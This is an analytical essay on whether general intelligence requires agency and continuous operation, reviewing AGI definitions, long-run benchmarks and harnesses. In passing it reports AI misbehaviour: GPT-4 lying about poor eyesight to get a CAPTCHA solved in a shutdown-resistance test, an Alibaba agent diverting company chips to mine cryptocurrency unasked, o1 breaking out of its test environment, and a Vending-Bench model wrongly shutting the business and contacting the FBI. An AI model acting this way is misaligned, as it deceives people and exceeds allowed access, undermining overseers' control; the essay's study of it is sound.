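Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, agree that only organisms are fully autonomous so far, but suggest that general intelligence might come from systems that nobody would describe as agents. Definitions of "agent" are so loose that some include thermostats and soap bubbles, and Gardner and Baulin think the concept carries over human ways of seeing that may hold research back. They offer their suggestion as a direction for research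 and have no such system to show, but their position shows that one can accept the biological view of agency and still deny that general intelligence requires agency.

### The start button

Calderonio's argument begins with the Alignment Research Center's 2023 test of whether GPT-4 could gain resources and resist shutdown. GPT-4 encountered a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block programs, and after a hint from the testers it asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers prompted GPT-4 to reason about its reply but did not tell it to lie, and it made up the excuse that it had poor eyesight. Calderonio asks whether the lie was GPT-4's own action or merely part of a process that people had started.

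Calderonio imagines a car factory that runs without workers, except that a person must press a button to start each production cycle. One day a part is missing. The robots change the design, make a substitute from other parts, and finish a working car that nobody planned. In his view the robots still haven't decided anything, because the ability to adapt was part of the program the person started. The same would be true if the factory could make any object, because somebody would still have to press the button and name the object. He therefore grants that AI systems can be general but denies that they can be agents, and suggests that perhaps only living things can act.

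Calderonio acknowledges that people also need triggers, but he replies that someone woken by an alarm clock can choose to stay in bed, whereas a program can't refuse to start. He argues that adding a rule to make the program refuse at random wouldn't change this, because the refusal would express the programmer's will. He also rejects a comparison with children, who learn from their parents but grow out of their control. He argues that a program still needs an input before it does anything, however capable it becomes.

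Saying that an AI needs someone to press a start button can mean that it needs a trigger, that it cannot refuse, or that its purpose comes from outside. The need for a trigger is a superficial limit, since a loop can feed each output back in as the next input and keep the system running for years after one press. Today's models already refuse many requests, using standards they got from training, much as people get theirs from upbringing. People's thoughts also start from things they didn't choose, such as memory, habit and hunger, even in a sensory deprivation tank.

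Outside influences help produce everyone's purposes, so a test that ruled out such influences would leave nobody with purposes of their own. Under Sekatskaya's more useful test, a change in an agent's goals is its own if it follows from the agent's stable values and way of reasoning, but not if somebody else simply overrides them. People often pass this test, and a machine could too, although models that developers retrain every few months are poor candidates.

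Calderonio's strongest argument concerns responsibility, his main subject. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon does so by choice and knows it might make mistakes, so the commander can't escape responsibility by blaming the machine. This seems right, and it would still be right if the weapon were a brilliant strategist.

### Lists of what an agent needs

Other recent work proposes properties that a system must have to be a real agent. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists four: the system persists and accumulates experience, it is autonomous, it is directed at goals, and it works in open environments, where it must interpret for itself what it finds. A system could meet the goal condition with a goal that somebody assigned to it. Sekatskaya's list for digital agents is more demanding and includes self-preservation, initiating actions, psychological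 continuity, responding to reasons, and a stable personality.

*Critique of Agent Model* (2026) adds the requirement that a genuine agent's goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning belong to the system itself. It calls a system "agentive" if these arise from within, and only "agentic" if engineers supply them through a harness. The paper proposes an architecture that would build all five into the system, with a separate world model for simulating what might happen and a learned component that regulates the rest.

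The distinction is useful for deciding what a model can do by itself. It seems too strict as a condition on intelligence, because people keep much of their goals and self-discipline in calendars, contracts and other people's expectations. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model with Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to guide his actions. They describe this as his way of regaining his lost agency. If notes can restore Shelby's agency, it is hard to see why keeping goals in a file should disqualify a machine.

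### Competence without standing goals

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, professors at the University of California San Diego who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, deny that intelligence needs autonomy. Johnson, writing for the university about their 2026 argument, reports that they define general intelligence by breadth (ability across many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). They conclude that language models already have it, to the extent that individual people do.

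They reach this conclusion partly by rejecting conditions that no person meets or that only reflect human biology. In their view, a generally intelligent system needn't be perfect, master every task, think as people do, or surpass them. It doesn't need a working body either, since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They then look for the kind of evidence we use to judge intelligence in people, which they divide into three tiers. The lowest consists of ordinary conversation and literacy. The middle tier includes gold medals at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The highest consists of revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. The professors say the leading models have reached the lower two tiers.

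They also say that the growing autonomy of AI systems doesn't contribute to their intelligence, though it makes responsible design more urgent. The example of the mathematician supports this claim for final goals and for starting work without being called. The claim shouldn't be extended to choosing sub-goals, because a system that can't decide what to try next will fail at most hard problems, including those in the middle tier.

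In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described how AI might be broadly competent without standing goals. He proposed that very advanced AI could take the form of many services, each doing a limited task, with some developing new services as people needed them. Together they could do everything a single general agent could, but no part of the collection would have a lasting goal for the world as a whole. In a post quoted in the forum comment *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler also writes that he takes the importance of worries about agents for granted.

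In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe a single system of this kind, called Scientist AI. They divide agency into intelligence, the means to act, and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a system that only estimates the probability of each label for a picture has no preference about which is right. Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would produce theories that explain the data, each with a probability. An inference machine would take a question and a possible answer and return the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories. It would keep nothing from one question to the next, and it could help design experiments by predicting their results.

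Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A program could repeatedly query it about what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, and feed back the result. This loop would add a goal and a way to act, while all the knowledge would remain in Scientist AI. However, Scientist AI is a research plan, and nobody has shown that a system trained this way would match ordinary models.

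It may even be hard to keep goals out of a model. *Goals Without Authors*, from LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, distinguishes explicit agency, where a harness prompts a model to keep going until a task is done, from implicit agency, which a model picks up in training. Models learn to imitate people who have goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for pursuing objectives. LawZero's most striking example comes from Alibaba, whose researchers reported in December 2025 that one of their agents, without being asked, had opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted the company's chips to mining cryptocurrency. Mining cryptocurrency need not have been the agent's final goal, since money and computing power are useful for almost any task.

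### Why agents might beat tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems that act will end up more intelligent, efficient and valuable than systems that only compute answers for people. An agent can choose what to compute, which data to look at and which experiment to run next, and can learn to make these choices better, while a tool has to work with whatever people give it. Suppose two equally capable systems have a year to learn chemistry. If one is given a fixed library and the other picks each experiment to settle whatever it is least sure about, the second will probably know more by the end.

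Chai and Railton similarly call agency a core part of how AI systems can become more intelligent. Every action tests an expectation, so an agent learns from the difference between what it expected and what happened. Their example is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. According to its developers, it improved as they removed human input. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training for effectiveness tends to make systems more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test.

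Gwern's argument is the best reason to expect general intelligence and agency to arrive together. But in each example, the system chose how to pursue a goal that people had given it. AlphaZero chose moves to win games it had been built to win, and o1 was repairing a test that it had been set to pass. The argument therefore supports a need to choose sub-goals, including what to learn, but doesn't support a need for final goals of the system's own. It also concerns how a system gets its abilities. Once an agent has learned chemistry, someone could switch it off and turn it back on only to answer questions.

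### Agents left without a task

Some researchers have looked for goals more directly, by running agents without giving them a task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, put six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in a loop where each model's output became its next input. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply. The prompt told each model that it was an autonomous agent with no external task and could do what it wanted. Szeider ran each model three times, for ten cycles each time.

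None of the agents sat idle, and their behaviour fell into three patterns:

- In seven runs they set themselves projects. One agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a variant of an algorithm based on ant trails, wrote a program to test it, and found four bugs by reading it through, since it couldn't run code.
- In four runs they did experiments on themselves. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, and then began by reading its notes instead.
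- In seven runs they wrote philosophy about their own nature.

GPT-5 and o3 took up projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 always turned to philosophy. No agent asked for more abilities or tried to carry on after its session ended. Szeider attributes the patterns to training data rather than self-awareness.

The consistency is less impressive than it sounds, because Szeider set the models' temperature between 0 and 0.2. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words, so at such low settings three runs from the same prompt would tend to go the same way. The prompt set no task, but it described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore.

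A much larger experiment had a different result. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) placed ten models, several of them small or more than a year old, in simulated public offices. Each office was a folder of records for a job such as dividing a city budget or planning hospital staffing. The records contained problems that needed a decision, and nothing changed unless the agent changed it. In 1,800 runs, the prompt was open-ended, such as "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. About 80% of the runs ended at the limit with nothing written. In 600 further runs, the agents were asked for a short summary of the files, and they produced something in 86.0%.

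Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, while Apertus-8B produced something in 90.0% of its open-ended runs, the most initiative of any model by this measure. But more than half of Apertus-8B's runs yielded only boilerplate, and it was one of the least useful models.

Kozachek and Srivastava also tried the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing", which requires a model to infer an unstated goal. Nine of the models behaved almost as before and worked on one of the problems in only 3.1% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 87%, though in 35% of its runs it wrote something that contradicted the records. Inferring what people want is evidently separate from having goals of one's own, since a model may do little with its freedom because it fails to infer what people want, and a model that infers this well may still have no goals of its own.

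Agents stated that they needed an instruction in about a third of the open-ended office runs, compared with 1.2% of runs with the same prompts in an empty folder. Perhaps the records in the office suggested that someone had a particular task in mind. The agents had no way to ask what it was, so the experiment counted them as inactive even when they wanted to ask.

*OpenLife* (2026) left six agents running on the chat service Discord, and they eventually sent more spontaneous messages than replies. But it counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so a slow reply would count, and the share of spontaneous messages would rise whenever people lost interest. The agents ran on OpenClaw, whose default instructions state that an agent has no independent goals and encourage it to stay silent when idle. Instructions like these can make an agent passive, just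 as Szeider's could make one busy.

### Why activity is weak evidence of goals

"Do what you want" is still a request, and a model can satisfy it by producing whatever its training makes likely when an AI is told it is free. For example, it may imitate the many stories in which machines become conscious and wonder what they are. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which adapts an instruction-following agent to set its own tasks, rightly says only that such agents appear to choose their own goals.

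Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in both of the main experiments. It stayed active in all three of Szeider's runs, but with Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended prompts it produced something in only 32.2% of runs in the offices and 10.7% in the empty folder. The studies measured activity differently, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, if the model had a strong final goal of its own, one would expect to recognise it in all of these settings.

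Idleness is also weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence. Developers train assistants to wait for instructions, so an agent that leaves a city's budget alone may be doing so only because nobody asked it to make changes.

Better evidence would come from interfering with a project an agent has taken up. Someone who cares about Lisbon's trams keeps reading about them after the conversation has moved on, and finds another library when the first one closes. An experimenter could reword the prompt, offer the agent an easier project, or obstruct its work, and see whether it returns to the original project. Szeider's ten cycles were too few for such a test, and Kozachek and Srivastava make no claim about what their agents intended.

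## How the requirement changes a test of AGI

Most AI tests consist of giving a system a question and checking its answer. Such a test can show that a system proves theorems or plans trips, but not whether it would remember a correction a week later or do anything useful without being prompted. Whether a test of AGI has to check these things depends on how the tester defines AGI, and the well-known definitions differ on this point.

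### What the definitions demand

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" but doesn't explain "highly autonomous". The phrase most naturally means that the system can do a job without someone supervising every step, which requires unaided duration. Many jobs last for months, so a system could hardly outperform people at most of them without retained state and some way to learn. But employees mostly pursue their employer's goals, so the definition doesn't require a system to have final goals of its own. A system that switched off every night could also meet the definition if it got the work done.

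*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates autonomy separately from ability. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile. The autonomy scale describes how people use the system, from a tool, through a consultant that acts only when called on, to a fully autonomous agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but the owner may still choose less, so an Expert AGI that only answers questions is still an Expert AGI. Morris and colleagues do count the ability to learn new skills, which they consider a prerequisite for generality. They don't specify how long the system must keep a new skill, so learning within a context might be enough.

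*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that compares a system with a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, each worth 10%. One of the ten is storing new long-term memories. The tester teaches the system something in one session and asks about it in another, with external tools such as internet search switched off. For example, the system might have to match names to faces after "48 hours' worth of experiences", or use a cipher it learned two days before. After a week's worth of experiences, it might have to follow a user's preference for the Oxford comma without a reminder. GPT-4 scored 27% overall and GPT-5 scored 57%, but both got zero for memory storage.

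Hendrycks and colleagues don't require an AGI to run continuously. They use a separate term, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a system that can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they expect it could arrive before or after AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues add up ten scores, so a system could reach 90% without storing any long-term memories. They admit that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results with geometric means, which give much more weight to low scores. Nine perfect scores and 1% for memory storage have an ordinary average of 90% but a geometric mean of 63%. A single score of zero would make the geometric mean zero, which seems too harsh. If Henry Molaison, the patient who could form almost no new conscious memories, had scored zero for memory storage,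 this method would have given him zero overall, although he could reason and hold a conversation.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to testing a system only once. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems in a new session tomorrow, and a single test today would miss the drop. Reynolds proposes teaching a system new material, then testing it immediately and again after 24 hours, 72 hours and a week. If it scores 90% at first and then 81%, 72% and 63%, it has kept 90%, 80% and 70% of what it learned, which gives a retention index of 0.8. Reynolds argues that a system unable to retain anything lacks something essential to general intelligence. Yet the paper's example weights give memory storage only 7% of the total, less than Hendrycks and colleagues give it.

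The only definition here that requires all five properties comes from Every's *Toward a Definition of AGI*, an essay by the company's chief executive, Dan Shipper. He proposes that AGI is achieved "when it makes economic sense to keep your agent running continuously". He expects such an agent would have to learn from experience, manage its memory, find and pursue useful goals, contact its user when necessary, and be reliable enough for people to leave it on. He likes the definition because anyone can observe whether people switch their agents off, and he thinks the threshold can't move.

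The threshold moves with prices. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. An agent that wakes every half hour and reads 2,000 to 5,000 tokens each time would cost $0.96 to $2.40 a day in input. If it reads 100,000 tokens each time, it would cost $48 a day, or less if some of the text is cached. An agent that saves its owner $10 a day might pass Shipper's test with a harness that reads the smaller amount and fail with one that reads the larger, even though the model is the same.

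A reader commented below the essay that servers and fridges are also worth leaving on. Shipper could reply that an agent worth leaving on must have the abilities he lists. In that case, those abilities are what make it an AGI, and leaving it on is only a sign that it has them.

The table compares these definitions with five tests. Two are theoretical: the universal intelligence formula of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, and the anytime test of José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which adds a time limit. Three are in use: METR's time horizon, the simulated business Vending-Bench, and the simulated smartphone Gaia2. "In practice" means the definition doesn't mention the property, but a system could hardly do well without it.

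| Definition or test | Background computation | Retained state | Learning during operation | Initiative | Unaided duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | No | In practice | In practice | No final goals needed | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues | No | Where a task needs it | Yes, new skills | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reynolds | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
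| Shipper, in Every | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no limit |
| Universal intelligence | No | In practice | In practice | No | In steps, not hours |
| Anytime test | No | In practice | In practice | No | Up to the time limit |
| METR's time horizon | No | Within a task | No | No | Yes, in human working time |
| Vending-Bench | No | Yes | Helpful | Starting actions | Yes, in simulated days |
| Gaia2 | No | Within a task | No | Little | Minutes |

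### Tests in which the world waits

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in *E*

Here π is the agent, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose total reward has a limit. *V*(μ, π) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

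Nobody can calculate the score exactly because *K* is incomputable. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) attributes this to the halting problem, which is that no program can always determine whether another program will ever stop. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) suggests that testers might replace *K* with a measure by Leonid Levin that also depends on how long a program runs. But that is the running time of the environment's program, so the agent's speed still wouldn't matter.

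*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. This resembles a game of chess by post with no deadline. If one player thinks about the game all week and another thinks only when a letter arrives, but they always choose the same moves, they get the same rewards and the same score. The first player's extra thinking might lead to better moves, but the second could do all of it after opening the letter, since the opponent will wait.

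A test of this kind therefore can't detect background computation. In the formula, π is only the rule that determines which action follows each history of actions, observations and rewards. Two systems with the same rule count as the same agent, whatever they do between turns. Retaining state and learning do improve an agent's score, because the agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and has to work this out from earlier turns. The agent doesn't need initiative, because the rewards set its goal.

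Hernández-Orallo and Dowe introduced real time in their 2010 anytime test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) describes it as a test for agents of different levels and speeds of intelligence. The agent has a fixed amount of physical time in each environment and completes as many turns as it can. The environments start simple and become harder as the agent succeeds. The tester can stop at any time and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

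If a timed test scores an agent by its average reward per turn, the agent can raise its expected score by choosing when to stop. Suppose it plays a game of pure luck in which it wins or loses 1 point with equal probability each turn. If it wins the first turn, it can stop and keep an average of 1. If it loses, it can play once more and finish with an average of 0 or −1. Its expected score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25, although it has no skill. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe prevent this by giving an agent less credit for its earlier rewards the longer it has done nothing.

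The anytime test detects whether an agent is slow, but not whether it computes in the background. The environment responds at once and then waits for the next action, so the agent never has an idle period in which to prepare. To find out whether a system uses idle time, the tester has to include idle periods in the test.

### What current long-run tests measure

METR's time horizon measures tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take skilled people, not by how long the AI runs. METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to those human times, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In December 2025, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At 80% reliability, the same model's horizon was 27 minutes.

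The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) similarly found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Newer models can do much more. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model completed 57.9% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 37.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

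A test that rewards long runs for their own sake can rank a worse system above a better one. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of office work on a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes per task and scored 65.7%, while Astra took about 40 minutes and scored 72.6%.

In Vending-Bench, published by Andon Labs in 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine business. It starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, emails suppliers, restocks the machine and sets prices. None of these tasks is hard, but the model has to keep doing them sensibly over a run that can exceed 20 million tokens. In the first experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for a person who tried it once. But its worst run ended with less than the starting amount. In one run, the model wrongly decided that the business had failed, closed it, and tried to report the continuing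 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

These failures had no clear connection to when the model's context window filled up, so a tester couldn't have predicted them by testing the window alone. The models in that experiment are old, but the design is still useful for testing how long a model can work unaided. It is less useful for testing speed, because the model can think about a single order for any length of time. Simulated time moves forward only when the model uses a tool or chooses to wait for the next day.

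Gaia2's tasks are short, but its clock keeps running while the model thinks, so it tests whether a system can act in time. The benchmark that simulates months of work tests whether a system can keep a job going that long. A system could do well on both and still do nothing between tasks.

### Choosing the length and number of runs

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an AI assistant can run a small office for a month. The job takes 1,000 steps, such as answering a letter or paying a bill, and the assistant gets each step right 99.9% of the time. If any error ruins the job and errors are independent, the chance of success is

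0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

or 37%. In a test of 100 steps, the same assistant would succeed 90% of the time and seem fairly dependable. To succeed about 90% of the time over 1,000 steps, it would need to get 99.99% of them right.

Most errors in an office do no lasting damage, because somebody notices them. If the assistant caught and repaired nine out of ten of its errors in time, only one step in 10,000 would do lasting damage, and the assistant would reach the 90% without making fewer mistakes. A long test therefore measures the ability to recover from errors as much as the ability to avoid them. Bengio and colleagues report that in early 2026 leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

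Measuring the error rate in a short test and using it to calculate the results of a longer run would be much cheaper, but this assumes that an error is as likely at step 900 as at step 9. The Vending-Bench failures suggest otherwise, and so does the case of Summer Yue, whose agent behaved well for weeks until a larger inbox overflowed its context. A test run therefore has to be long enough for the context to fill several times, for old facts to go out of date, and for early mistakes to have consequences, however many days that takes.

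The tester also needs several runs, because one success might be luck. If the assistant succeeds in 7 out of 10 month-long runs, the best estimate of its success rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 89% by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples. The assistant might therefore fail more often than it succeeds. For a second assistant that succeeded in 4 out of 10 runs, the interval would be 17% to 69%. The two intervals overlap so much that the tester couldn't be confident which assistant was better.

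With 56 successes in 80 runs, the interval would shrink to between 59% and 79%. The tester could do all 80 runs at once and finish in a month, but would have to pay for more than six years of running time. Scoring each week or each task separately would give more data from the same runs. But a misunderstanding on the second day may spoil everything after it, so the tester learns less from four weeks of one run than from single weeks of four runs.

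### Delays, silence and interruptions

A test that requires timely action needs a clock that keeps running while the model computes. The results then depend on the hardware as well as the model, so the tester should publish the speed of both. Running the same tasks again with the clock stopped during computation, as Gaia2 did, shows how many failures came from slowness. In a month-long test, the tester could save time by speeding up the clock during quiet nights, but a system that computes in the background would then lose idle hours it might have used to prepare.

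A test of delayed recall needs a control, because a system may answer a question about last week correctly by guessing from the wording. The tester can ask the same question of a copy that never had the experience and compare the answers. What happens during the delay also matters, because a prompted system that nobody calls for a week has nothing new to process or remember from that time. That may be why Hendrycks and colleagues specify 48 hours' *worth* of experiences. A tester could present two days of material in an afternoon, but would then miss anything that the system does on a nightly schedule.

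To test initiative or background computation, the tester has to leave the system alone. The tester should plant something that needs attention, such as a bill due before the owner returns, in half of the quiet periods and nothing in the other half. The assistant should act only when something needs attention. This method is better than counting the assistant's actions, which would reward it for sending pointless messages. The tester should also include some problems where the right response is to prepare a decision and wait. OpenAI trained Astra to make this distinction when a user doesn't reply, continuing with sensible assumptions but holding back on consequential decisions.

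An assistant that finds the bill has shown initiative, but it might have done so by checking every hour on a timer. To find out whether working during the quiet period helps, the tester can run the two-copies test, keeping one copy switched off until the owner returns.

A tester can interrupt a system to see whether it can resume its work. One way is to cut the power at a random moment and restart the system from whatever it had saved. An assistant that was halfway through a payment must work out whether the money has gone, and not pay twice. The tester can also interrupt with an instruction. Earlier OpenAI models sometimes mistook a correction for a new goal and lost track of the original request. OpenAI says Astra does this less often. Shipper also requires that users be able to interrupt and redirect a continuously running agent. A test of long runs that doesn't check for this might give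 a high score to a system that nobody can stop.

If a system changes as it works, the tester also has to check whether it has lost skills, by running the same kinds of tasks on the first day and the last. The tester should give these tasks to a copy of the system, so that the system under test doesn't benefit from the practice. Some tasks should be unrelated to the office job, because new training is most likely to damage skills the job doesn't use.

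Systems with fixed weights need this check too, since bad or outdated notes can make a model perform worse. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman reports that some of the "skills" OpenAI had carefully built for its models now make Astra perform worse. Astra can often find a better approach than the one in the instructions. An agent that accumulates its own instructions for a year might have the same problem.

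Reynolds suggests comparing the two days by measuring whether a system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, but points out that this pattern does not change if every score falls by half. The tester therefore has to report the size of the scores as well as the pattern.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and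 no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

Brockman was more careful, telling Stratechery that "we're into the AGI era now" and that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross most people's threshold for AGI. AGI Society also quotes him as adding that he personally thinks "we're there", and notes that neither man specified a definition or a test.

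AI labs' claims about AGI are hard to assess without an agreed definition, because the same model meets some definitions and not others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI, because they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Agüera y Arcas still dates AGI to the point when machines mastered language. Astra and GPT-4 both easily meet that standard.

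Astra also has a good case for being a Competent AGI under the scheme of Morris and colleagues, which requires a system to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. It solved 97.6% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and did well in science, programming and office work. It probably matches the median skilled adult on a great many tasks. But Morris and colleagues don't propose a set of tasks for deciding whether a system meets the standard, and any such set would have to include learning a new skill. Forrester, a consultancy, reaches roughly this conclusion in the title of its report.

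OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar, requiring AGI to be highly autonomous and to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two tests of practical computer work. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 53.6% and 18.1%, so Astra's advance was large only on AutomationBench. These scores don't directly compare Astra with people, but they make it hard to argue that it already outperforms them at most paid work, even without the autonomy requirement.

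The score proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues depends on what the tester counts as memory. If memory has to come from the model itself, a model with fixed weights scores zero for storing new memories, and its total can't exceed 90%. In Codex, Astra can keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for details that the notes leave out. If a harness loaded such notes in a new session and the tester accepted them as memory, Astra might earn much of the remaining 10%.

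Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether AGI requires a model that learns continuously or whether writing things down is enough. Brockman answered that whether memory is in the weights or on a scratchpad is a detail, and that what matters is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt. He was also surprised by how far models had got by writing things down. His position is reasonable if AGI is defined by what a system can do. But the claim of AGI then applies to the whole system rather than to Astra alone, and someone still has to test whether the notes work after a week.

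The universal intelligence formula would give Astra a score if anyone could compute it, but it sets no threshold for AGI. Applying Shipper's definition would require data on whether owners of Astra agents leave them running and benefit from doing so. Marcus prefers a test he drew up with Miles Brundage, in which a system must succeed at eight or more of ten tasks. Forrester criticises him for this because Marcus had helped write the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, and because some of the ten tasks seem to require superintelligence.

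None of the headline results for Astra came from a month-long run with idle periods and delayed recall. Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning within individual unfamiliar games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, warns that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. AGI Society adds that people shouldn't credit Astra with what other systems have done. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, came from a stronger internal model, and Astra only helped formalise and check it.

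Someone who thinks AGI requires continuous operation could accept all of a system's published scores and still consider the claim that it is AGI unproven, even if those scores would reasonably satisfy someone who requires only breadth and skill.

### Ability and deployment

One objection to long-run tests is that their results depend on how people choose to use a system, not only on what it can do. Morris and colleagues make "potential, not deployment" one of their six principles. If a system must work in the open world before it counts as AGI, then legal, social and safety concerns affect the verdict. For example, a government ban on unattended agents could keep a system from qualifying without making it any less intelligent. A careful company might also restrict a very capable model, while a careless one lets a weaker model run for months.

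This objection is decisive against Shipper's definition, which depends on what people find worth paying for. It also applies to any test that counts an assistant's silence as inability when its developers have trained it to wait. Before testing initiative, the tester should give the system permission to act and the means to do so.

The reply is that until someone has seen a system use an ability, the claim that it has the ability is only a prediction. An assistant that has never worked for longer than a day may be able to work for a month, but there is good reason to doubt it, because small errors add up. Morris and colleagues would presumably agree, since their principle requires a demonstration that the system can perform the tasks. They also accept that a system can perform worse in practice than on a benchmark. For example, they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 "Expert" in theory but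 perhaps only "Competent" when ordinary users operate it, because they find it hard to write good prompts.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because an assistant can be tested for a month in a simulated office without being deployed. No customer depends on it, no law prevents the test, and the tester can switch it off. The two sides disagree mainly about how much evidence from short tests should count. Employers routinely hire people for permanent jobs after a few hours of interviews, without checking that applicants can remember what happened a week ago. They can assume so because nearly all of the thousands of other people they have known could remember that far back.

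Testers don't know which short tests predict how a new AI system will perform on a month-long test. They could find out by giving many systems both kinds. If the short tests predicted the long results well enough, a future system might not need the month-long test. But a change in how a harness compresses context, or a new method of updating weights, could make those predictions unreliable, and testers would then have to run the long test again.

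## How to separate the system's abilities from the software around it

When an AI assistant runs an office for a month, the result depends on both the model and the software around it. The model writes the letters, but its only record of which bills are due may be a file of notes, and it may look for unpaid bills only because a timer starts it each morning with a developer's checklist. A tester can treat all of this as one system when the question is whether the assistant can run an office, but testing what the model can do requires finding out how much each part contributes.

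### What a harness can supply

Harnesses differ widely. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, compared the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. The number of tools the model can call ranges from none in Aider, where the user does all the navigating, to 37 in Moatless Tools. The agents use seven strategies for shortening their context. Some follow a fixed sequence of steps, while others search through a tree of possible repairs. Rombaut ran no benchmarks, because a score would mix the effect of the harness with the effect of the model.

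The table relates eight components a harness can supply to the five properties of continuous operation. A component creates a property if adding it makes the system meet the property's definition. It imitates the property if the system only appears to meet the definition, usually because a person has done the relevant work.

| Component | Can create | Can imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Unaided duration, by telling the model to carry on | Initiative, if they name the action; learning, if a developer adds the lessons |
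| Tools | Retained state, if they save files | Learning, if a developer adds a tool for the new task |
| Stored memory | Retained state; learning, if notes help with new cases | Learning, if the notes only repeat old answers |
| Trimming or summarising of context | Unaided duration, at some cost to retained state | None |
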